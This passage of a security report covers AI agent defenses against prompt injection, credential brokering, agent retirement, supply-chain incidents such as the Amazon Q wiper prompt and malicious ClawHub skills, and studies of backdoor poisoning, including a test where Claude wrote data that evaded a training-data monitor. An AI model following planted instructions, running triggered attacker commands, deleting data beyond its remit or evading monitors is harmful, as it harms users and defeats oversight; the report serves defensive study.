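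*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival tracking system called NeuroTaint, measured some of these weaknesses. FIDES caught 17 of 40 cases in which data influenced the agent's later choices without being copied, and NeuroTaint caught 37. In 140 cases where no data had passed from source to destination, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in a smaller group of 14 cases with several sources on overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES in 9.

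### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
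| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average of the four figures falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some failures are by design. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variables or read data it didn't need. A better model reduces these errors. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

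*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a particularly low task completion rate for CaMeL, which finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), although none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. The paper's own system completed 59 tasks and had a low but nonzero attack success rate. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, so 30% may not be the best it can do. Setup matters a great deal for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, explains that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Developers therefore have to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

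CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because real products usually make an ordinary agent ask for approval before it does anything consequential. The earlier tests let the ordinary agent act freely but gave the protected one no chance to ask. When neither could ask for approval, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

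PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own system, completed 59.1% of the tasks. It builds on FIDES but gives the planning model the rules and labels, so the model can choose steps that the rules permit. With a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Some of the savings come from asking the user to endorse a source once instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten errands, for example, the user can endorse the whole email. This makes that one answer more important, because a user who doesn't notice a planted eleventh errand has marked the attacker's instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious requests, which is optimistic given how few of Anthropic's paid testers did so.

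An agent that works through the screen is harder to protect, because it normally needs a new screenshot after each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. Their plans average about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, this approach keeps up to 57% of the leading models' performance.

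Planted text can't add new steps to such a plan, but a fake button can steer the agent down one of the existing branches. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could trick the agent into clicking it and opening a malicious site. Labels help less here than with email, because a rule can check an email's recipient, but the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

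### Keeping credentials away from the model

Passwords and keys need stricter treatment than other private data because a thief can use them to gain further access. OpenAI advises companies to give each task a token that identifies the agent, the user it works for and the purpose, rather than give agents long-lived or shared credentials. A trusted service exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action.

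A short lifetime soon makes a stolen credential useless. A narrow scope would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database with a key meant for web domains. Keeping the credential out of the context stops the model from copying it into a message and keeps it out of the provider's records.

A program outside the agent's reach, called a broker or custodian, can hold the key for the agent, as in the cloud version of Claude Code. In SUDP, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it.

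A broker prevents theft of the key, but without a check on each operation it does not prevent misuse. A hijacked agent with access to a mailbox can still request every message in it for as long as the task runs. Brokers do limit what malicious software can steal from the agent's files, because the keys are stored elsewhere.

### On the device or in the cloud

A model that runs entirely on the phone or computer keeps the data away from the provider and the network. However, many assistants that companies call "on-device" do only part of their work there, according to *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a report by the Chinese government research institute CCID (赛迪研究院). A small local model handles simple, frequent requests, while harder ones go to a large cloud model. Screen images often go to the cloud too, and users usually can't find out whether the company trains on them.

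Local processing also gives little protection against someone who controls the device. 赛迪研究院 warns that if stored files are unencrypted, a person who takes over the operating system or steals the storage can read the model files, user data and logs.

Attested cloud hardware is meant to give users of a large remote model some of the privacy of a local one. The server's processor encrypts a protected program's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Before sending any data, the user's device verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches a version it accepts. It then encrypts the data so that only the protected program can read them.

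This protects the data from the cloud company's employees and from an intruder elsewhere on the server. If the company also publishes the code, outsiders can check whether the program stores what it receives, which nobody can do for Doubao's screen images. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose all the data.

The choice between the two depends on whom the user distrusts and how capable a model she needs. Neither protects her from prompt injection, because malicious instructions in the text an agent reads can still make it email her files to a stranger, even if the model it runs on is private.

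### Retiring an agent

A user or company retiring an agent should first stop all of its work. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper agent can keep running after the agent that started it has changed plans, and that a message waiting to be sent can outlast its approval. The user or company should delete the agent's program near the end, because its settings may be the only list of the accounts it could use.

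The next step is to cancel the agent's keys at each service. OpenAI treats this separately from stopping the agent, because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and canceling a key doesn't halt work in progress. The agent's device permissions also need to be removed, especially accessibility access and Full Disk Access.

After that, the user can delete the agent's memory, its saved conversations and any temporary copies, both on the device and in the provider's account. Summaries and drafts are easy to miss, and they may still contain text the agent copied from files it can no longer open. A company may need to keep some logs in case it later discovers a theft, but it can strip out the message contents and set a date for deleting the rest.

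The user can't delete some copies, such as an email the agent has already sent. If the provider trained a model on her conversations, deleting them from her account won't remove their influence on that model, so she has to opt out of training before she starts using the agent.

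## Add-ons, packages and updates as a way in

For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, anyone who installed or updated the well-known Claude Code extension from the official marketplace of the Cursor code editor could receive a tampered copy. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the copy collected information about the computer and tried to open a connection that would give an outsider access to it. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites an Anthropic employee who said that the copies on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected.

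An agent's software supply chain is all the code and instructions the agent depends on, and the people and systems that produce and deliver them. Any supplier can pass on an intruder's changes, which then run with the permissions the user gave the agent.

### What one agent depends on

| Part | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program | The Claude Code extension | Its developer and the marketplace that distributes it |
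| Libraries | LiteLLM, which connects programs to many companies' models | The maintainers, or anyone who steals their publishing keys |
| Add-ons | A skill that summarizes videos | The publisher |
| Connectors | A program that lets the agent use a code-hosting site | Whoever maintains the code or runs the server |
| Updates | A new version of any of these | The same people, long after the user first checked the product |

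The user chooses the agent and perhaps a few skills, but rarely sees the libraries, which often depend on further libraries.

A connector can run on the user's computer or on its provider's server. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that someone who takes over a local connector's source code can make it copy data to an outsider, and that users receive the change through routine updates. Unit 42 recommends repeating the safety check after every update. It considers remote connectors generally safer if the user trusts the company that runs them, although an agent can still misuse the tools they provide.

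Agents can also install new packages themselves. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was designed to make Codex install a malicious package.

### Why an add-on is riskier than a library

A library is code that runs with the rights of the program that loads it, so it can do serious damage. A skill can contain code too, but its main part is a text file of instructions for the model. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.5% of skills in a large sample from two marketplaces had instructions but no scripts. A scanner that looks for dangerous code will miss a sentence that asks the agent to include the user's login keys in its answer.

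*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a literature review, cites experiments in which a few lines of text in a skill were enough to redirect an agent. This resembles prompt injection from a web page but is harder to defend against, because a system like FIDES can label a web page as untrusted, whereas people install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions.

Liu and colleagues also describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. The user approves the whole skill once, and it can then read files, download code and contact the internet without further permission. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as a tool for making GIFs could install ransomware.

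### Four incidents

#### Amazon Q, July 2025

An intruder added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, as AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports. The intruder got in through an access token in the build system that had broader rights than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder used the token to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

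That version came out on July 17. Researchers warned about it on July 23, and Amazon released a corrected version the next day, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), but that figure covers every version since its launch.

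#### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a tool for building software projects, is downloaded millions of times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account (Strumpflohner, 2025), an automated check on proposed code changes ran text that any outsider could write. Attackers used this flaw to steal the project's npm publishing token, and on August 26 they released malicious versions of several packages.

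When a developer installed one of these versions, a script searched the computer for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools already on it to help. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, identify the tools as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. Nobody had tampered with the tools, but an agent that can read all of a user's files is useful to any malicious program that can start it.

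The script uploaded what it found to public pages on GitHub. The security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. The packages were available for four hours. The timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that an editor extension from the Nx team installed the new versions automatically, so some developers received them without asking.

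#### OpenClaw's skill registry, early 2026

Attackers didn't need to break into ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, because they could publish there under their own accounts. When the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills in the registry, it found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign. By February 16, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

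Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as video summarizers or cryptocurrency trackers, and claimed to need another program first. That program stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. ClawHub responded by scanning every skill. However, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scans had failed to block between February and May. One was still available in mid-May, although other researchers had exposed it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

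Two of the five contained instructions for a financial scheme instead of conventional malware. One was presented as an adviser on banks and brokerages, but it made the agent recommend links that earned its publisher a commission. The agent fetched the list of recommended products from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change it at any time without editing the skill.

#### LiteLLM, March 2026

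Attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials while its maintainers were running Trivy, a security scanner that had itself been attacked. LiteLLM's build system used whatever version of Trivy was current. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the build shared one environment, so the altered scanner could read the credentials.

On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. These collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from the computers that installed them. According to Trend Micro, the malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed a machine. That machine's user may never have heard of LiteLLM, since, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a connector running inside Cursor had installed it.

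LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI operates the registry and published a timeline. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, many of them probably by automated systems. LiteLLM released a clean version through a rebuilt process on March 30.

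### How many skills are dangerous

Koi counted skills that set out to do harm. Liu and colleagues counted skills with weaknesses, which are far more common.

They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code. After removing duplicates, very short entries, skills in languages other than English and skills whose source had disappeared, they had 31,132. A pattern-matching scanner and a set of AI filters picked out 12,847 of these, and a language model then read each one in full. The final count was 8,126 skills with at least one weakness, or 26.1%. (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* attaches this percentage to the original 42,447, which is a mistake.)

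Two security researchers labeled 200 skills by hand to check the method. The system's warnings were correct 86.7% of the time, and it found 82.5% of the skills the researchers considered weak. Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are weak, allowing for these errors and for variation in the language model's verdicts.

| Most serious weakness | Share of all skills | Examples |
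|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, code that collects credentials |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Sending data to a fixed outside address, using administrator rights |
| Low severity | 12.8% | Libraries without a fixed version, needlessly broad permissions |

A weakness in a skill gives someone an opportunity to do harm, but the skill's author may be honest. Nearly half of the 8,126 skills had only low-severity problems, which usually come from carelessness. The 5.2% are skills with patterns that Liu and colleagues say strongly suggest malice. However, they assigned severity to each pattern in advance, without judging the author's intent, so the figure is not a count of malicious skills. When they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

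More than those 23 skills could be malicious. The researchers examined only a small share of the others by hand, and 7,353 skills had disappeared before the analysis, some perhaps because a marketplace had removed them. The method also missed malicious requests phrased in innocent-sounding language. It found prompt injection in only 0.7% of skills, which may be partly because prompt injection is hard to detect.

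The study also found that skills with scripts had weaknesses more often than those with instructions alone (40.6% against 24.2%), and that recently updated skills were no safer than neglected ones.

OpenClaw published a larger set of scans in June 2026, covering 67,453 skills on ClawHub. One tool flagged a risk in half of them, but only 0.31% were malicious, according to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA SkillSpector exposes scan gaps*. Any two scanners overlapped on at most 8.5% of the flagged risks, so whether a skill gets a warning depends heavily on which scanner checks it.

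All these figures describe skills at one moment. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly treated skills as fixed, although publishers keep changing them. Attackers have exploited this by copying skills and later adding code that steals credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of these copies had reached 1.7 million downloads.

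### Signatures

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The user's computer can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key released exactly this file. A related record, called provenance, shows which source code and build system a package came from.

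The malicious Nx packages lacked the usual provenance record, which is how the maintainers knew that the packages had not come from their build system. But npm did not require the record, so developers' computers installed them anyway. Nx now checks provenance in several places where it runs the latest version of its own software.

Checking provenance would not have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon's own process built and released version 1.84.0 and a signature from Amazon would have been genuine. A signature proves who the publisher is, but that publisher can be malicious, careless or unaware of an intruder. On an open registry like ClawHub, a criminal can sign a skill as easily as anyone else.

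Signatures also depend on protecting the right to publish. After their incidents, Nx and LiteLLM both adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces a permanent publishing key with a short-lived token for an approved build system. However, a flaw in npm's version of the scheme exposed more than 1,500 packages to attackers, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

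### Pinned versions and delayed updates

Pinning a package means specifying one particular version to install instead of the latest. PyPI recommends a lock file that also records each package's hash, so the installer can reject a file whose contents have changed.

The LiteLLM incident shows how much pinning can help. At its normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, the library would have been installed roughly 260,000 times while the malicious versions were available. Those versions were downloaded 119,000 times, about 45% of that total, which suggests that a little over half of the installations were pinned to an earlier version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its libraries, was unaffected because it was also pinned.

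However, a pinned skill can still fetch new instructions from a website, as the false financial adviser did. The installer also has to enforce the pin. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), researchers disclosed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

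Pinning for too long leaves old security holes open, so users eventually have to update. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. This gives researchers time to find malware before most people install it. PyPI advises users to make exceptions for urgent security fixes, so an attacker who disguises malware as such a fix may avoid the delay.

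Cooldowns also rely on someone noticing malware in a new package before the waiting period ends. Volunteers and security companies scan new packages without installing them in real projects, but the LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a user's machine. If everyone waited three days before installing new packages, some attacks might go undiscovered for three days longer.

The table shows how these measures would have worked in the four incidents.

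| Measure | Amazon Q | Nx | ClawHub skills | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing packages without valid provenance | No effect, because Amazon released the code itself | Blocks the packages | No effect, because the attackers were the publishers | Blocks them only if LiteLLM had already published provenance records |
| Pinning an earlier version | Works until the user updates | Works until the user updates | No effect on skills that were malicious from the start | Works until the user updates |
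| Waiting three days | Too short, because detection took six days | Works, because the packages were gone in four hours | Unreliable, because some skills stayed up for weeks | Works, because PyPI acted within three hours |

### Registry review, declared permissions and inventories

Since February 2026, ClawHub has sent each new skill to VirusTotal, where a language model examines its instructions and code. ClawHub approves skills that receive a clean verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans skills every day in case they change. OpenClaw said at the time that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

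The security firm AIR tested security scanners with a harmless fake skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. In June 2026, ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner and a "Skill Card" that describes what each skill does and where it came from. ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's description, according to *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026).

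Skills can also declare the permissions they need, and Pirch and colleagues propose that the harness enforce these declarations. Even then, some permissions are too broad to reveal much about what a skill will do. *Agent Skills in the Wild* gives the example of a code-review skill that declares the right to read files and run commands, and the right to run commands covers almost anything an attacker might want to do.

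An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists every part of a program and its version. It helps people find out whether an attack affected them, though it can't block one. LiteLLM advised users to check their computers, build systems and deployment records for the two bad versions, including copies that another program had installed. For an agent, a useful inventory would also cover skills and connectors, with a hash for each, since a skill's instructions can change while its name stays the same.

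### Secrets along the chain

An installation script can usually read every file that the user can, as the Nx attack showed. It can also read environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store keys in them. Commands that an agent runs have the same access. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent untrusted commands to run in an environment that contained secrets, and the agent accessed the secrets in all 10 attempts. This small test shows that the problem is easy to produce, but not how often it occurs in real work.

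Build systems need particular care because they often hold more powerful keys than the developer's laptop. Goel notes that even a sandboxed agent may be able to start a build that runs outside the sandbox and has permission to change a live product.

LiteLLM's maintainers are dividing their build into separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A scanner needs to read the code but doesn't need the key that publishes a release. If only the publishing step can obtain that key, a tampered scanner can't steal it. Nx requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, so control of the source code is no longer enough to publish a package.

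Users can similarly limit what an installation can access by installing new packages in a sandbox or a separate account without their personal files, and by starting the agent with only the keys its task requires. Strumpflohner recommends keeping keys in a credential manager instead of plaintext files.

Stolen keys still work after the bad package is removed. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run the malicious versions to treat every credential on the affected system as stolen and replace it, including cloud keys, database passwords and login keys. The maintainers also replaced their own publishing credentials and accounts. PyPI warns that attackers use keys stolen from one developer to publish malware in that developer's packages, which then steals more keys.

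The Nx maintainers had the malicious packages removed within hours, but on August 28, two days after the attack, the thieves began using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private projects public. Canceling the tokens at GitHub before then would have prevented this. The computer may also need checking, because some of the malicious ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept running after the user deleted the skill.

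## How training data, models and memory are poisoned

The malicious packages and skills of 2025 and 2026 contained code or instructions that an investigator could read. A poisoned model is harder to inspect, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that nobody can read line by line. Even if the rest of the agent's software is exactly what its developer released, the harness can still run a harmful command that the model produces.

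### How a backdoor forms

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the text in its training data a more likely output. Suppose an attacker adds examples in which an unusual phrase is always followed by the same kind of response. Each adjustment on these examples strengthens the link between the phrase and the response. If the phrase appears nowhere else in the data, the other examples may do little to weaken that link, and the phrase becomes a trigger for that response.

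Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write this as a rule for choosing actions. If *o* is everything the agent observes at one step and *t* is the trigger, a backdoored agent follows

π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *o* contains *t*, and π(*o*) = π\*(*o*) otherwise,

where π\* is the normal way of choosing actions and π† is the attacker's. An ordinary test uses ordinary tasks, so *o* doesn't contain *t* and the tester sees only π\*. A longer test of the same kind doesn't help. A tester could try to guess the trigger, but the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited.

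Researchers measure a backdoor in two ways. The attack success rate is the percentage of tests with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Performance on clean inputs is how well the model does without the trigger, usually compared with an unpoisoned model. An attacker wants both to be high, because a developer would soon replace a model that did its normal work badly.

### The 250-document study

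Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text mostly from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text. Under this assumption, poisoning the largest models would take an unrealistic amount of poisoned text, because larger models train on more text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. To check their results, they also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration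 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The hidden behavior, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

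The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

That is about one token in every 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data.

Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, but an attacker would still have to get them into the data that a developer collects and filters. The experiment assumed this had already happened. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. If that estimate is even roughly right, getting poisoned text into 0.00016% of the data is not an attacker's main obstacle.

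The study provides much less evidence about harmful behavior. The only other behavior the researchers tested in pretraining was a switch from English to German. They tested obedience to harmful requests only in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that comes later. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and none of their models acted as an agent. More complicated behavior might also need more poisoned documents.

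### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The hidden behavior was to download and run a program from the attacker's address. An attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

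The backdoor survived the clean training. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command for 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ability tests.

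These percentages count a request as a success if the agent succeeded in any of 32 tries. An agent that succeeded in only 8% of independent tries would therefore score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, and this argument is reasonable when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The results depended heavily on the type of trigger. In the figures above, the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in the user's own request, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker must plant in something the agent reads, the rate for the largest agent was 10.5%.

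The dose was also about 240 times that of the 250-document study, since a 0.1% share is 100 million tokens here. The attack's success rate on the largest agent stayed above zero at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier dose. So a small dose can have some effect on an agent, but nobody has shown that 250 documents would make one reliably run an attacker's command.

The attack rarely worked right after pretraining. It became effective only after fine-tuning on clean data had taught the model the format of a conversation, so a developer who tested the model before fine-tuning could have missed the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

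Clean training does remove some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to make models obey harmful requests after a trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but it left their backdoor almost unchanged. One possible reason is that this collection teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters the first backdoor but has little to do with downloading a program, as in the second.

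### Poisoning the records an agent learns from

Developers often train an agent on records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. To collect enough records, they have a strong "teacher" agent work through many tasks, then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on the results. *Malice in Agentland* tests three ways an attacker could compromise this process. The attacker could supply some of the records, plant instructions in the web pages or tools the teacher uses, or publish a base model that already has a backdoor.

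Boisvert and colleagues used a simulated customer-service job and simulated websites. The hidden action was to send the user's data, or a description of what the user wanted, to the attacker's server.

| Point of entry | Dose | Success in customer service | Success on websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected task records | 100 poisoned records added to about 4,000, or 454 to about 45,000 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
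| The teacher's environment | 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000, or 1,242 out of about 54,000 | 100% | 91.7% |
| Pre-poisoned base model | A model trained with 50% or 25% poison, then fine-tuned on clean records | Over 90% | 100% |

In each row, the first dose is for customer service and the second is for websites. When the attacker supplied customer-service records directly, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked almost always. A small-scale test of suspect data is therefore misleading, because half the poison may have no visible effect.

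The paper's new idea is to poison the environment, which requires no access to the developer's data. The teacher model reads a page with planted instructions and follows them, and the record of its mistake goes into the smaller model's training set. To distinguish this from ordinary prompt injection, the researchers also tried the same planted text on the smaller model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 91.7% on websites.

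The base-model result is less surprising, since a quarter or half of that model's training records were poisoned. It shows that a strong backdoor survives training on thousands of clean examples, but not whether a weak one would.

#### The checks that failed

In the customer-service test with a poisoned environment, fine-tuning raised the share of completed tasks from 22.6% to 43.8%, because the model also learned to do the job from the poisoned records. A developer who watched only task scores would have seen an improvement.

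Boisvert and colleagues then tried four AI models that screen data for harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the records the attacker had supplied directly. The model that caught the most of these among the customer service records also flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones, apparently because it reacted to any address or card number.

Screening did better in one case, where a model called AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the website records from the poisoned environment with no false alarms. But more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records would have remained, and in the experiment with directly supplied records, a backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned records. The researchers conclude that the attack would still work, which is plausible, though it assumes that the threshold from one experiment applies to the other.

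Two guardrail models that checked the agent's observations and actions while it worked made little difference. A detector that looks for unusual changes in the weights caught every attack on the pre-poisoned models, but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless website tasks.

Further training did not stop the attack either. The researchers rewarded a poisoned agent for completing clean tasks. After three rounds, its completion rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so it did not penalise a theft that left the task intact.

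Less discreet attacks are easier to notice. When the hidden action was to open the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. These experiments also favoured the attacker, because the agents already had a tool or command that could send data out and the attacker knew which actions they could take. Larger versions of the model, with up to 32 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable.

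### Poison that passes inspection

The screening models in *Malice in Agentland* were general-purpose products, but a monitor built for training data has also been evaded. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, stress-tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The researchers had Claude write fine-tuning examples that would pass the monitor and leave a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. Claude could practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

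The test builds on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A model can therefore learn something from data that no individual example openly contains. Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe their game as deliberately one-sided, because a real attacker would not normally have the monitor to practice on. Anthropic also has other defenses, and it never deployed the resulting models. The result matters most when attackers can obtain a similar monitor, or can submit data many times and see what gets through.

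Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a poison stronger, which casts doubt on testing suspect data by itself. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. A new copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered 72% of questions in German if the user gave that first name, and none if the user gave another name.

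Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned lists, since general instruction data with no lists of numbers had no effect in this experiment.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that training mostly links German to the number task rather than the name, because both appear in every poisoned example and the task is more prominent. Ordinary conversations contain no number task to trigger the German. On their account, the clean examples contain the same task without the German, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

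The researchers express this in a simple statistical model. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the share of the hidden behavior that appears after the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is only a name, so *c* is much larger than *a*.

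With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 matching clean lists, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and *L* rises to about 76%. If *q* = 0, the clean lists drop out of the formula and *L* stays at 3%. The model matches the general pattern of the results, but it doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can sometimes work without any clean ones.

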